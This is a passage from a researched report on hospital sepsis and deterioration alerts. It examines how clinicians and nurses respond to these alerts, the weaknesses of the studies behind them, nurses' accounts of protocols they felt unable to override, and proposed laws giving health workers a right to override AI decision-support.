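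The answers also reflected clinicians' judgment. Clinicians confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated for patients whose records later met a definition of sepsis. The published totals imply that they confirmed only about a quarter of the alerts they evaluated for other patients. If they had clicked at random, the two shares would have been about the same.

Still, about half of the 10,644 confirmations were for patients whose records did not meet the definition. Some of those patients may have had sepsis anyway, because researchers disagree about how to identify it from records. Others may have received antibiotics they didn't need, but the Johns Hopkins team could not measure overprescribing.

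Interviews with 13 doctors and 7 nurses at one of the hospitals suggest why so many clinicians answered. The interviewees preferred TREWS to the rule-based pop-up it had replaced, which reappeared whenever a doctor opened the chart, even if the doctor had already recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. TREWS was more accurate, and at this hospital it alerted only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared, so clinicians could usually check its warning at the bedside. Few understood how the model worked, and most didn't think they needed to. They trusted it because colleagues had endorsed it or because they had watched how it behaved with different patients.

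### Which septic patients clinicians dismissed

The Johns Hopkins researchers examined 2,463 septic patients whose alerts clinicians had evaluated within three hours. To be fairly sure that these patients had sepsis, they included only those who later received a substantial course of antibiotics, usually at least four days. Clinicians had dismissed the alerts for 712 of them (29%).

Clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert if the patient was younger, lacked key symptoms of sepsis or was severely ill in ways that something other than sepsis could explain. They were also more likely to do so in the evening and overnight. The researchers suspect that busy clinicians saw dismissing the alert as quicker than evaluating the patient and completing the documentation. Emergency clinicians and those who had recently used TREWS dismissed fewer of these alerts.

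An alert adds little for a patient with fever and low blood pressure, since most doctors would suspect sepsis without it. It could add much more for a patient without the usual symptoms, but clinicians were more likely to dismiss it for these patients. Some of these dismissals may have been correct at the time, because clinicians were assessing whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, and sepsis can develop later.

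In the interviews, doctors said they relied on their own judgment when they disagreed with TREWS, and several mentioned cues they could see only at the bedside. One emergency doctor said the system "can't help you with what it can't see." Clinicians suggested two things that could persuade them to act before symptoms appeared: evidence from trials, or the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who later turned out to have sepsis.

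### Why confirmed alerts went with faster treatment

The Johns Hopkins team compared how quickly antibiotics were ordered for 3,775 septic patients who had no antibiotic order when the alert appeared and received antibiotics within the next 24 hours. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the median time from alert to antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than when clinicians dismissed the alert or left it unanswered (95% confidence interval 1.66 to 2.00). Any evaluation within three hours, whether or not it confirmed the alert, was associated with a 1.12-hour reduction.

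A companion analysis by Adams and colleagues examined deaths among septic patients whom TREWS had flagged before antibiotic treatment began. It included 6,877 such patients out of 590,736 monitored, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours.

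A weakness of both comparisons is that a doctor who confirms sepsis already believes the patient has it. Suppose that 70 of 100 septic patients have obvious symptoms and get antibiotics within an hour, while the other 30 have puzzling symptoms and wait four hours. If doctors confirm the alerts for the first 70 and dismiss the rest, confirmed patients will get antibiotics at least three hours sooner, even if the alerts had no effect on treatment.

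The doctor's belief is a confounder, a factor that affects both the response and the outcome. Workload is probably another. On a crowded night shift, doctors may leave alerts unanswered and take longer to order antibiotics. Confounding could bias the comparison of deaths in either direction. Doctors were more likely to dismiss alerts for severely ill patients, which would make confirmation look protective. But they are probably also more likely to confirm obvious sepsis, which is often advanced, and that would make confirmation look harmful.

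The researchers adjusted for age, chronic illness, severity, symptoms and the time of day, among other things. Adjustment helps only with what the record contains, so it couldn't fully account for a doctor confirming an alert because the patient looked gray and was breathing hard. Confirmation predicted better outcomes, but it's unclear from the results how much of the difference came from someone answering the alert. The commentary that reported the 13% figure for Epic describes the TREWS study as a trial, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to a group.

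Two of the researchers and their university also had a financial interest in the result. They are entitled to revenue from Bayesian Health, which has a license agreement covering the technology. One of the two researchers, Suchi Saria, founded the company.

Researchers can avoid the problem by starting the comparison after the clinician has answered. Leisman, Deng and colleagues enrolled patients only once a clinician had acknowledged a sepsis alert and indicated that sepsis was likely, then alternated weekly between follow-up with and without automated reminders. Because every patient's clinician had already agreed with the alert, this design gives a fairer test of what should happen after an acknowledgement, but it can't show whether asking for one helps.

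### Three answers for nurses in San Diego

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a sepsis model called COMPOSER, which the University of California San Diego introduced in two emergency departments in December 2022. The alert went to nurses, who open charts more often than emergency doctors do. It appeared when a nurse opened a flagged patient's chart, listed the model's main reasons, and offered three answers. A nurse who chose to notify the doctor could send a message from the same window.

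The researchers later checked how each answer related to the time septic patients waited for antibiotics after arriving. The table compares each answer with leaving the chart without answering.

| Nurse's answer | Alert stayed off for | Antibiotics, compared with no answer |
|---|---|---|
| No infection suspected | 8 hours | 13 hours sooner (interval 27 hours sooner to 0.1 later) |
| Sepsis treatment or workup in progress | 12 hours | 19 hours sooner (5 to 34) |
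| Will notify doctor immediately | 12 hours | 20 hours sooner (8 to 32) |

Boussina and colleagues emphasize the last row and suggest that these notifications explain why fewer patients died. The first row gives reason to doubt that. A nurse's answer that she saw no infection could hardly have caused the patient to get antibiotics sooner, yet these patients got them an estimated 13 hours sooner than patients whose nurses didn't answer, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance. In the second row, treatment or tests had begun before the nurse answered. Most likely, unanswered alerts were more common when care was slow for other reasons. The difference of about seven hours between patients whose nurses notified the doctor and those whose nurses saw no infection has the same problem as the TREWS comparison, because nurses presumably called the doctor about the patients who looked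 septic.

Nurses said they would notify the doctor for about 55% of alerts and gave no answer for 5.9%. The other two answers together made up the remaining 39% or so, so nurses dismissed no more than that share as showing no infection. The workload was small, at about 235 alerts a month across the two departments, or fewer than two per nurse.

Nurses may also have passed on many false alarms. In earlier testing in the same setting, COMPOSER's positive predictive value was 20%. If that held in practice, about 47 of the 235 monthly alerts were true, but nurses said they would notify a doctor about some 129 patients. At least 80 of those patients a month, or nearly three a day across two busy departments, would not have been about to develop sepsis. That is tolerable if doctors simply took another look. The study did not examine whether patients without sepsis received unnecessary antibiotics.

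### Fewer deaths than the model expected

In the five months after COMPOSER's launch, 9.5% of septic patients at the two San Diego departments died in the hospital. Using a statistical model of earlier trends, Boussina and colleagues estimated that 11.4% (95% confidence interval 9.8% to 13.0%) would have died without it. The difference of 1.9 percentage points equals 22 fewer deaths than expected among 1,152 patients. Staff also completed the recommended set of sepsis tests and treatments for 53.4% of patients, compared with an expected 48.4%.

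Before the launch, the death rate was 10.3%, so the observed fall was 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points, more than half of the estimated benefit, depend on the model's prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. That prediction is plausible, since the five months included winter, when septic patients tend to do worse. The decrease was significant at only one of the two sites, a hospital that serves many poorer patients.

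An alert can also change who counts as septic. Patients counted only if they had a blood culture, at least four days of antibiotics and signs of organ dysfunction. If COMPOSER led doctors to test and treat more mild cases, the death rate among septic patients would fall even if no lives were saved. The departments recorded about 7.2 septic patients a day before the launch and 7.9 afterwards, an increase of roughly 10%. In the extreme case, where the alert found all the extra patients and all of them would have survived anyway, including them would by itself lower an expected death rate of 11.4% to about 10.3%. The true effect is probably smaller, because the season could also explain the increase and the patients' average severity didn't change.

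Many other studies may have the same problem. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that patients were 19% less likely to die with an alert system in place. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2021) write in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* that most research on sepsis screening compares periods before and after a change. They warn that counting milder cases may exaggerate the benefit in such studies, or account for all of it. Their paper is the protocol for a trial designed to avoid this problem.

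### A required response on Saudi wards

The trial, called SCREEN, ran from 2019 to 2021 at five hospitals run by Saudi Arabia's Ministry of National Guard Health Affairs. *JAMA* published its results in 2025. The alert fired when a patient met at least two of three criteria within 12 hours: low blood pressure, fast breathing and reduced alertness.

Unlike TREWS, SCREEN required a response from two people. A pop-up told the bedside nurse to notify the medical team and record that a physician had received the message. The ward's charge nurse got a notification on a mobile device. When a physician opened the patient's file, another pop-up requested an assessment, with four possible answers:

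- Yes, the condition is consistent with sepsis. This switched the alert off for 24 hours.
- No, it isn't. This switched the alert off for 12 hours.
- Remind me later. The pop-up returned the next time a physician opened the file.
- I am not from the primary team. The pop-up returned in the same way.

The last option matches a common reason for dismissing Epic's sepsis alert, as does "workup in progress" in San Diego. With options like these, clinicians don't have to record a disagreement when they have none. But in SCREEN, answering "yes" stopped the pop-up for twice as long as answering "no", so physicians who only wanted to stop it had a small incentive to answer "yes".

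A dashboard also showed managers what share of alerts nurses and physicians on each ward had documented and how long they took, and managers received reports every two weeks. Even so, nurses acknowledged alerts for only 73.4% of flagged patients and physicians for 72.3%, according to a summary of the results in Critical Care Reviews. Clinicians at Johns Hopkins eventually answered 89% of alerts they were free to ignore. These rates are not strictly comparable, but requiring a response doesn't guarantee a higher response rate.

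SCREEN's advantage was that it assigned the alerts at random. In this stepped-wedge trial, the alert first ran in all 45 wards without being shown to staff. Every two months, five more wards, chosen at random, began to show it, until all of them did. The researchers compared all patients admitted to wards with visible alerts with all those admitted to wards with hidden ones, whether or not anyone answered the alert. This meant that neither a doctor's belief about a patient nor the number of mild cases diagnosed could determine who was in which group.

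### Deaths, tests and treatment in SCREEN

Within 90 days, 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2%) on wards with visible alerts had died in the hospital, compared with 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) on wards with hidden alerts. These raw rates are almost identical, but after adjustment the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). That would mean one death prevented for every 206 patients screened.

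Adjusting for the time period matters so much because wards switched from hidden to visible alerts over time, so most patients with visible alerts came from later months, during the COVID-19 pandemic. On admission, 11.8% of patients with visible alerts had a COVID-19 diagnosis, compared with 5.2% of those with hidden alerts, and more had weakened immune systems. If later patients were more likely to die whatever the wards did, equal raw death rates could hide a real benefit. The researchers had planned this adjustment in advance.

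As in San Diego, the benefit is the difference between actual deaths and the deaths a model predicted. SCREEN's model is more credible because at most points in the trial some wards had visible alerts while others did not, which allowed a direct comparison under the same conditions. But the pandemic affected wards unevenly, and the hospitals converted some of them into intensive care units partway through, so the researchers had to exclude data from those periods. A small error in adjusting for the pandemic could create or hide a difference of half a percentage point.

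Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality* criticized the *JAMA* article for not discussing whether the difference was clinically important and for not specifying in its conclusion that the deaths were in-hospital deaths. The second criticism is important because the trial counted anyone discharged before day 90 as alive. The first seems less persuasive because preventing one death per 206 admissions would easily justify a pop-up. The main doubt is therefore whether the effect is real.

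Clinicians did test and treat more. The raw figures for patients who triggered the alert were as follows.

| Test or treatment | Visible alert | Hidden alert |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate blood test within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| Blood cultures during the ward stay | 60.3% | 49.9% |
| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 80.8% | 72.2% |

The lactate test helps show whether tissues are getting enough blood, and guidelines recommend it when doctors suspect sepsis. Physicians acknowledged alerts for 72% of flagged patients, but only 14% had the test within 12 hours. Many physicians may have answered "no", or the patients may already have had the test.

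Some other results were worse with visible alerts. After adjustment, patients had 30% higher odds of a new infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often causes illness after antibiotics. Based on the rate on wards without visible alerts, that is roughly one more infection for every 700 patients. The odds of starting dialysis or a similar kidney treatment were 20% higher, and those of an emergency resuscitation call were 24% higher. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* notes that the additional calls may not reflect a rise in cardiac arrests. But fewer patients needed drugs to support their blood pressure, and fewer acquired drug-resistant bacteria.

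It is odd for an alert to prevent deaths while more patients need dialysis and resuscitation. Patients who would otherwise have died might have survived long enough to need dialysis. Or the adjustment might not have fully accounted for how sick the later patients were, in which case it could have underestimated the reduction in deaths as easily as it overestimated the harms.

SCREEN tested a package that included the alert, the required responses, the dashboard, feedback to managers and staff training. It provides randomized evidence that the package may save lives, but not that requiring acknowledgement contributed to the effect. To test that, a trial would need to use the same alert on every ward and require a response on only some wards.

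### Randomized trials of newer models

Reviews published in 2026 describe several randomized trials of machine-learning alerts, with mixed results. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) tested one such alert at four children's emergency departments. Its models were designed to identify children who did not yet have septic shock, a dangerous failure of circulation caused by sepsis, but were likely to develop it, so that more of them could be treated before shock began.

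About 39% of the children received early treatment whether or not the alert was visible, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 scoping review of research related to nursing. At that rate, there was plenty of room for improvement. The visible alert also had no material effect on shock or on the time to antibiotics.

A machine-learning alert at a hospital in Thailand helped somewhat. According to the 2026 review of AI in internal medicine, 68.4% of septic patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% in the control group. But the control group was already getting antibiotics quickly, and the median wait was only four minutes shorter with the alert (46 minutes versus 50). That difference is unlikely to affect survival much, although some patients who would have waited longest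 may have gained more.

The same review covers a randomized project with 598 emergency patients that flagged the warning in the record and automatically sent it to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with this approach and 3.0 hours in the comparison group. Over the following four weeks, patients spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5 in the comparison group. Strom had suggested a similar automatic notification after the Philadelphia trial of a block on orders.

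Columbia University has completed two trials on who should receive a sepsis alert, using a rule based on signs of body-wide inflammation. *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* enrolled 25,668 patients, and *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Inpatients* enrolled 12,284. Each trial compares alerting nurses, prescribers, both or neither, so it can separate the effect of alerting nurses from that of alerting prescribers, which SCREEN could not do.

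## Nurses required to act on or check AI alerts

A nurse in San Diego could silence a sepsis alert for eight hours by recording that she saw no infection. Nurses at some other hospitals have told journalists that alerts came with tasks they were not free to decline. Much of the evidence about these arrangements comes from news reports, a union survey and hospitals' evaluations of their own programs, so it is weaker than evidence from randomized trials, but it covers the people who do much of the work that alerts create.

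### A blood draw in Sacramento

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure it was wrong because she thought the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukemia. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* retells her account from a June 2023 *Wall Street Journal* article. Beebe said that hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol for a flagged patient, and that she needed a physician's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was wrong. "I can't know why. I just have to do it," she said of such alerts. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs, and the test was negative.

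UC Davis, however, said that it recommended these protocols but did not require them, and that an override could lead to discipline only if it was "blatantly against standards of care." It said a nurse who felt strongly that the protocol made no sense for a patient should use clinical judgment and contact the physician.

In both versions, a nurse who wants to skip the blood draw ends up calling a physician. They differ on whether the physician has to agree, and a nurse who isn't sure whether she needs that agreement has good reason to draw the blood.

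The negative test doesn't show that drawing the blood was a mistake. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 98 of the 114 flagged patients do not have sepsis, so most tests would come back negative even if testing all 114 were a sensible policy. The patient's leukemia can distort the white blood cell count, which many sepsis criteria use, but it also makes a serious infection more likely.

### A refused instruction in Nevada

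Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* includes an account from Adam Hart, who has been a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, for 14 years. He says he was helping in the emergency department a few years ago when an elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. Following the protocol, the charge nurse told Hart to put her in a room at once, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

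Hart then noticed a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear a large volume of fluid, and he warned that the fluid might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, but Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and instead ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

A hospital spokesperson would not discuss the case, but said the hospital sees AI as one of many tools that support but do not replace its staff's expertise and judgment.

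The alert may well have been correct, since a patient with very low blood pressure could easily have had sepsis. Hart objected to the fluids, so a protocol with an exception for dialysis patients might have settled the argument, but a more accurate model would not have. The physician's decision supports Hart's caution, though nobody can know what the fluids would have done.

### Checking every alert in Modesto

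Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse and rapid response team member at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, told *Scientific American* that his colleagues have trouble trusting alerts from a centralized monitoring team. He estimated that about half are false, but hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one, which takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk.

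Kaiser replied that its AI monitoring tools support clinicians, that care teams still make the decisions, and that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors the systems. Kaiser did not address Mitchell's estimate or the policy in its reply.

If half the alerts are false, the positive predictive value is 50%, which is high by the standards of the sepsis models described earlier. The number of patients that staff must evaluate to find one true case is 1 divided by the positive predictive value:

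| Positive predictive value | Evaluations per true case |
|---|---|
| 50% (Mitchell's estimate) | 2 |
| 14.5% (Epic's sepsis model, one score per stay) | 7 |
| 4% (the same model, scored repeatedly) | 25 |

Mitchell could be right to object, even though two evaluations for every patient in trouble seems like a good use of a nurse's time. The burden on nurses and patients depends on how many alerts arrive in a shift, how long each check takes, and who goes without a nurse in the meantime. His estimate might also be too high or too low. A correct alert can look false if staff respond to it and the patient then stays stable.

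### How much the accounts can establish

The three accounts make it plausible that some nurses do not feel free to dismiss an alert. This matters regardless of the written policy, because nurses act on the rule they believe applies. Of the three hospitals, only UC Davis disputed the rule its nurse described.

The accounts can't show how common such conflicts are or whether patients do worse because of them. Journalists look for striking cases, and a nurse who grudgingly followed an alert and found sepsis is less likely to appear in an article about nurses and AI. The best-known example comes from Beebe, a representative of the California Nurses Association, a union that has campaigned for limits on AI in health care. Her position in the dispute doesn't make her account untrue, but readers should know about it.

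In 2023, UC Davis introduced the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, in its bone marrow transplant unit. Beebe told *Scientific American* that its alerts were vague and often led to nothing useful. Managers had told nurses that it could help detect bleeding in the brain early, but she pointed out that the first signs are slurred speech, poor balance or difficulty waking the patient, none of which the sensor measured. The hospital stopped using it after about a year and said its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

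A survey of 1,042 registered nurses by National Nurses United, the national union that Beebe's union is affiliated with, suggests that the problem extends beyond a few hospitals. According to Becker's Hospital Review, 24% said AI had prompted them to make patient care or staffing choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of those nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 31% could not override it. These percentages imply that about 160 nurses, or 16% of everyone surveyed, had disagreed with an algorithm they could not override on their own. The union opposes much of this technology, and nurses with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The question also covered staffing software, so the figure is not specific to alerts.

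*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) lists the AI tools nurses encounter in a typical day, based on focus groups with nurses. The report comes from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. It opens with a fictional nurse whose shift combines real nurses' experiences. An alert from a "virtual nurse," whose name and location she never learns, interrupts her and sends her to check on a patient at risk of falling.

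Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools and give them no guidance about who is responsible when a tool makes an error. Their evidence is a 2024 press release about a National Nurses United survey and the *Scientific American* article that contains Hart's and Mitchell's accounts, so on this point their report mostly repeats what the union and that article had already reported.

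### From a score to an instruction

Hart's account shows how an uncertain prediction can turn into an instruction. A model produces a score, and the hospital picks a threshold for flagging the patient. A committee attaches a protocol to the flag so nurses can start tests or treatment before a doctor is free. A charge nurse who sees the flag then tells a colleague to carry out the protocol.

Each step is reasonable, but together they remove the uncertainty in the model's estimate. The model might put a patient in a group of whom 14% have sepsis. By the time the nurse gets the instruction, the patient is being treated as a sepsis patient whose fluids are late. A nurse who objects then seems to be disputing a diagnosis, although nobody has made one.

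Objecting also takes longer than complying. Suppose the nurses recognize every false alert among the 114 in the earlier example. To illustrate their incentives with invented times, suppose also that following the protocol takes a nurse 5 minutes, reaching a physician and getting approval to skip it takes 15, and dismissing an alert without approval takes 1.

| What the nurses do | Calculation | Total minutes |
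|---|---|---|
| Follow the protocol for every patient | 114 × 5 | 570 |
| Follow it for the 16 with sepsis and get approval to skip the rest | 16 × 5 + 98 × 15 | 1,550 |
| Follow it for the 16 and dismiss the rest themselves | 16 × 5 + 98 × 1 | 178 |

When nurses need a physician's approval to override an alert, overriding it takes them almost three times as long as following it, not counting the physician's time. Without that requirement, overriding an alert saves nurses most of the work of following it. A hospital that requires approval would therefore see a low override rate even if its nurses thought most of the alerts were wrong.

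The risk of blame also encourages nurses to follow alerts. If a nurse dismisses a true alert, the patient may become gravely ill and the dismissal is on record, whereas following a false alert usually leads only to a negative blood test. According to Becker's Hospital Review, clinicians warn that staff who face penalties for overriding AI will come to rely on it more. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Lansing, Michigan, said that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations, which suggests that some would comply even without pressure.

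A rule based on pulse and temperature can trigger the same protocol and the same argument as a machine learning model. But a model's score gives the nurse less to dispute, especially when its workings are secret. According to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, published in 2021, Epic had not publicly shared the structure or parameters of its Deterioration Index, a score for spotting patients who are getting worse.

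### Whose judgment to trust

Hospitals have a serious reason to make alerts hard to dismiss. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians who promptly evaluated alerts for patients with sepsis dismissed 29% of those alerts, and a second opinion might have corrected some of the dismissals.

A model can also detect signs that a busy nurse misses. For *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, Hagland (2026) interviewed Goettl, the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise. Goettl worried that hospitals give nurses tools that add to their work without solving a problem, but he was enthusiastic about sepsis models. He described a patient whose heart rate goes from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125 over six hours. Only the last reading sets off an ordinary alarm, whereas a model can combine the trend with a slight fever, one episode of vomiting and an old wound infection that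 the patient forgot to mention.

Nurses notice things about patients that aren't in the record. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies medical algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, told *Scientific American* that the missing information includes how patients walk and answer questions. *The fifth vital sign?*, a 2019 study, found that a nurse's worry about a patient predicted deterioration within 24 hours. Researchers at Columbia University have built a model called Concern that uses this knowledge indirectly, by tracking how often nurses check on a patient and whether they write notes such as "seems off." Becker's Hospital Review reports that, in early results, the model gave warning 5 to 26 hours earlier than traditional methods.

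This research supports listening to a nurse who is worried about a patient when the software has not raised an alarm. But in Beebe's case, the software had raised an alarm and she was not worried. A nurse's lack of worry may not be a good sign that a patient is safe, even if her worry is a good sign of trouble. A hospital could test this by having nurses record their opinion of each flagged patient before starting the protocol, then checking how many of the patients they judged to be well later developed sepsis. If very few did, the hospital would have little reason to require a physician's approval.

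The case for requiring approval also depends on what happens if nobody asks for it. In the Philadelphia trial, a forgotten call to the pharmacist left a patient without a drug. Under a sepsis protocol, if the nurse doesn't call the physician, the patient gets the test or treatment. That default is tolerable for a blood draw, which usually does little harm to a patient without sepsis, but rapid fluids can do much more harm to someone whose kidneys have failed. A hospital could let nurses pause risky treatments without approval while still requiring approval to skip a test.

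### Sending the alert to someone else first

Hospitals can also send alerts to people away from the bedside and have them make the first decision, so that one busy nurse's oversight no longer determines whether a patient gets help. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* explains the reasoning. Hospitals created rapid response teams to rescue patients whose decline had gone unnoticed, but the teams still depended on individual ward staff to raise the alarm, and most of the remaining failures occurred at that stage.

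The Advance Alert Monitor, which Kaiser Permanente introduced in its Northern California hospitals, uses a model to estimate the risk that a patient outside intensive care will deteriorate. Nurses working remotely review the records of high-risk patients and pass on what they find to the hospital's rapid response team. They can therefore deal with some false alerts without interrupting anyone at the bedside.

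Gabriel Escobar and colleagues evaluated the program's staged rollout to 19 hospitals in a 2020 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared patients who crossed the alert threshold at hospitals running the program with patients who would have crossed it at hospitals that had not yet started. After adjustment, the risk of dying within 30 days was 16% lower with the program (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%).

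This comparison avoids the main weakness of the Johns Hopkins results. Patients in both groups had reached the same score, so a clinician's opinion of them could not determine their group. But the hospitals did not adopt the program at random, and other improvements in care over the same years could account for part of the difference.

Mitchell's description of a centralized team in Modesto sounds similar, but *Scientific American* does not name the system he was talking about. Even if it were the same one, his complaint and the lower mortality could both be accurate, because a program can save lives overall while sending nurses to many patients who didn't need them.

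Other hospitals have removed the screening step. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a study by Nahass and colleagues of an AI alert that activated the rapid response team automatically. The automatic notifications were associated with fewer inpatient deaths and more activations of the team. This association doesn't establish how much of the drop in deaths the alert caused, but the extra activations directly add work for whoever has to answer them.

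*Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) evaluated a system that sent abnormal vital signs from two ward areas of a British general hospital straight to the rapid response team.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,139 | 2,263 |
| Notifications to the team | 405 (18.9 per 100 patients) | 524 (23.2 per 100) |
| Deaths | 173 (8.1%) | 147 (6.5%) |

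At the earlier rates, the second group would have had about 428 notifications and 183 deaths. With the system, it had about 96 more notifications and 36 fewer deaths, or fewer than three extra notifications for each death avoided.

That would be a remarkably large benefit for the resources used, and it is probably too good to be true. The study compared two periods, so a change in the patients or their care could explain some of the drop. The numbers are also small, and a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 3.1 percentage points for the fall in mortality, so the true improvement could be negligible. On the other hand, orders not to attempt resuscitation rose from 99 to 135, so the second group was not obviously healthier. More of the notifications also led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs to open the airways, so the team was changing treatment as well as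 visiting patients.

The wider evidence is mixed. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, a 2026 scoping review, covers devices that monitor ward patients continuously and warn staff when a patient gets worse. Survival improved in 5 of the 12 studies that measured it and did not change significantly in the other 7. Of the 8 studies that counted calls to rapid response teams, 5 found fewer calls, 2 found more and 1 found no significant change. More monitoring does not necessarily lead to more emergency calls, perhaps because ward staff sometimes deal with a problem before it becomes an emergency.

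These programs give the bedside nurse even less choice than Beebe had, since the team is called automatically and comes whatever the nurse thinks. Yet deaths fell in the studies by Nahass and colleagues and by Subbe and colleagues. Despite the nurses' complaint, then, taking away a nurse's power to stop an alert is not harmful in itself.

These alerts differ in what they trigger, which may matter. An automatic call brings people who can examine the patient and decide to do nothing. The protocols that Beebe and Hart described went straight to a test or treatment, so no one reconsidered unless someone objected. If an alert leads only to another examination, a false one wastes time. The lost time, which was Mitchell's complaint, can still be serious when the team's members have other patients.

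### Who answers for an override

A nurse can be blamed whether she overrides an alert or follows it. If she overrides a correct alert, the log may show that she dismissed a warning. If she follows a wrong one and the patient is hurt, the hospital or the software company might argue that she should have overridden it.

California's legislature tried to deal with both problems in 2026 by passing AB 2575. The bill would have required hospitals and clinics to tell staff in writing that they could override a decision-support system. According to LegiScan's *CA AB2575*, this covered workers providing direct care who judged, within their scope of practice, that an override was necessary to meet the standard of care or comply with the law. The bill would also have protected workers from retaliation based solely on such an override, according to Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 rage against the machine*.

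The bill's other main provision would have barred a defense in lawsuits. According to CalMatters' bill database, anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system could not have argued that a worker's failure to override it was a "superseding cause," a later event that ends a defendant's liability for the original harm. A hospital that chose a faulty system, for example, could not have used that argument to shift responsibility to the nurse who trusted it.

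Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, according to GovBuddy's legislation tracker entry *AB 2575* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that on September 30 the governor vetoed two AI bills that would have protected health care workers and signed others that included limits on AI in patient care. Before the veto, National Nurses United said in *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that hospital corporations, health plans and technology groups had spent months lobbying against the legislation.

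The bill might not have helped in Beebe's situation anyway. It covered overrides necessary to meet the standard of care, and an unneeded blood test seldom falls below that standard. She might have had to show that drawing the blood would have been bad care, but her objection was that it was unnecessary. Hart, who thought the fluids could seriously harm his patient, would have had a stronger claim. Much would also have depended on how "scope of practice" was interpreted, because a hospital could argue that skipping a protocol is a physician's decision.

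Senator Edward Markey introduced the equivalent federal proposal, the *Right to Override Act* (2025), with Senator Richard Blumenthal in October 2025. Its stated purpose is to protect health professionals' independent judgment when they override the output of AI or decision-support software. MeriTalk reports that Markey cited nurses who cannot override such software without permission. The Senate referred the bill to its health committee, and LegiScan's entry for it showed no later action at the end of August 2026.

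A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, *HB4804*, addresses Beebe's other complaint, that she couldn't know why the alert had appeared. It would require employers to give registered nurses access to the data and key factors behind any AI recommendation used in direct patient care, and to train them on the system's known failures. It would also prohibit triage, admission, discharge and transfer decisions that rely solely on AI. The access and training could help nurses more than a right to override alone, because a nurse who can point to a specific error has a better chance of persuading the physician on the phone.

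Federal certification rules govern the software and leave others to decide who may override an alert. They also affect how much a hospital can find out about a model. Since January 2025, a certified record system that offers a predictive tool such as a sepsis alert has had to make 31 facts about it available, including its intended patients, known risks, training data and test results. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that HTI-5, a rule issued in October, removes this requirement, along with developers' duty to apply risk management to these tools. The old requirements apply until the changes take effect in late December 2026. Neither requirement covers the log of clinicians' responses to alerts.

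ONC, the office that issued the rule, argued that clinicians rarely opened these descriptions during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. Nonalgorithmic, a blog about AI in medicine, agrees that few clinicians read them at the bedside but argues that they were mainly useful to the hospital staff who buy and oversee the software. For example, before attaching a protocol to a sepsis model, a hospital committee could check whether the developer had tested the model on patients with leukemia. Under the new rule, hospitals will have to ask the vendor for this information, and Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring it in the purchase contract.

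The blog also urges hospitals to keep records of the alerts their staff override. As an example of what such records can show, it cites a Medicare pilot program in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the approval rate to 84%, reversing more than half of the AI's non-approvals. The public learned this only because a lawsuit forced the release of the program's records.

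Union contracts can give nurses a say before a hospital adopts an alert system. The contract at UC Davis allowed Beebe, as a union representative, to request a formal discussion with managers before the hospital introduced the BioButton. She asked how the sensor would work on different body types and how quickly nurses would have to respond to its alerts. By her account, the managers had few clear answers, and the hospital went ahead with the pilot.

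## The US veterans' health system's mandate to review patients flagged for opioid risk

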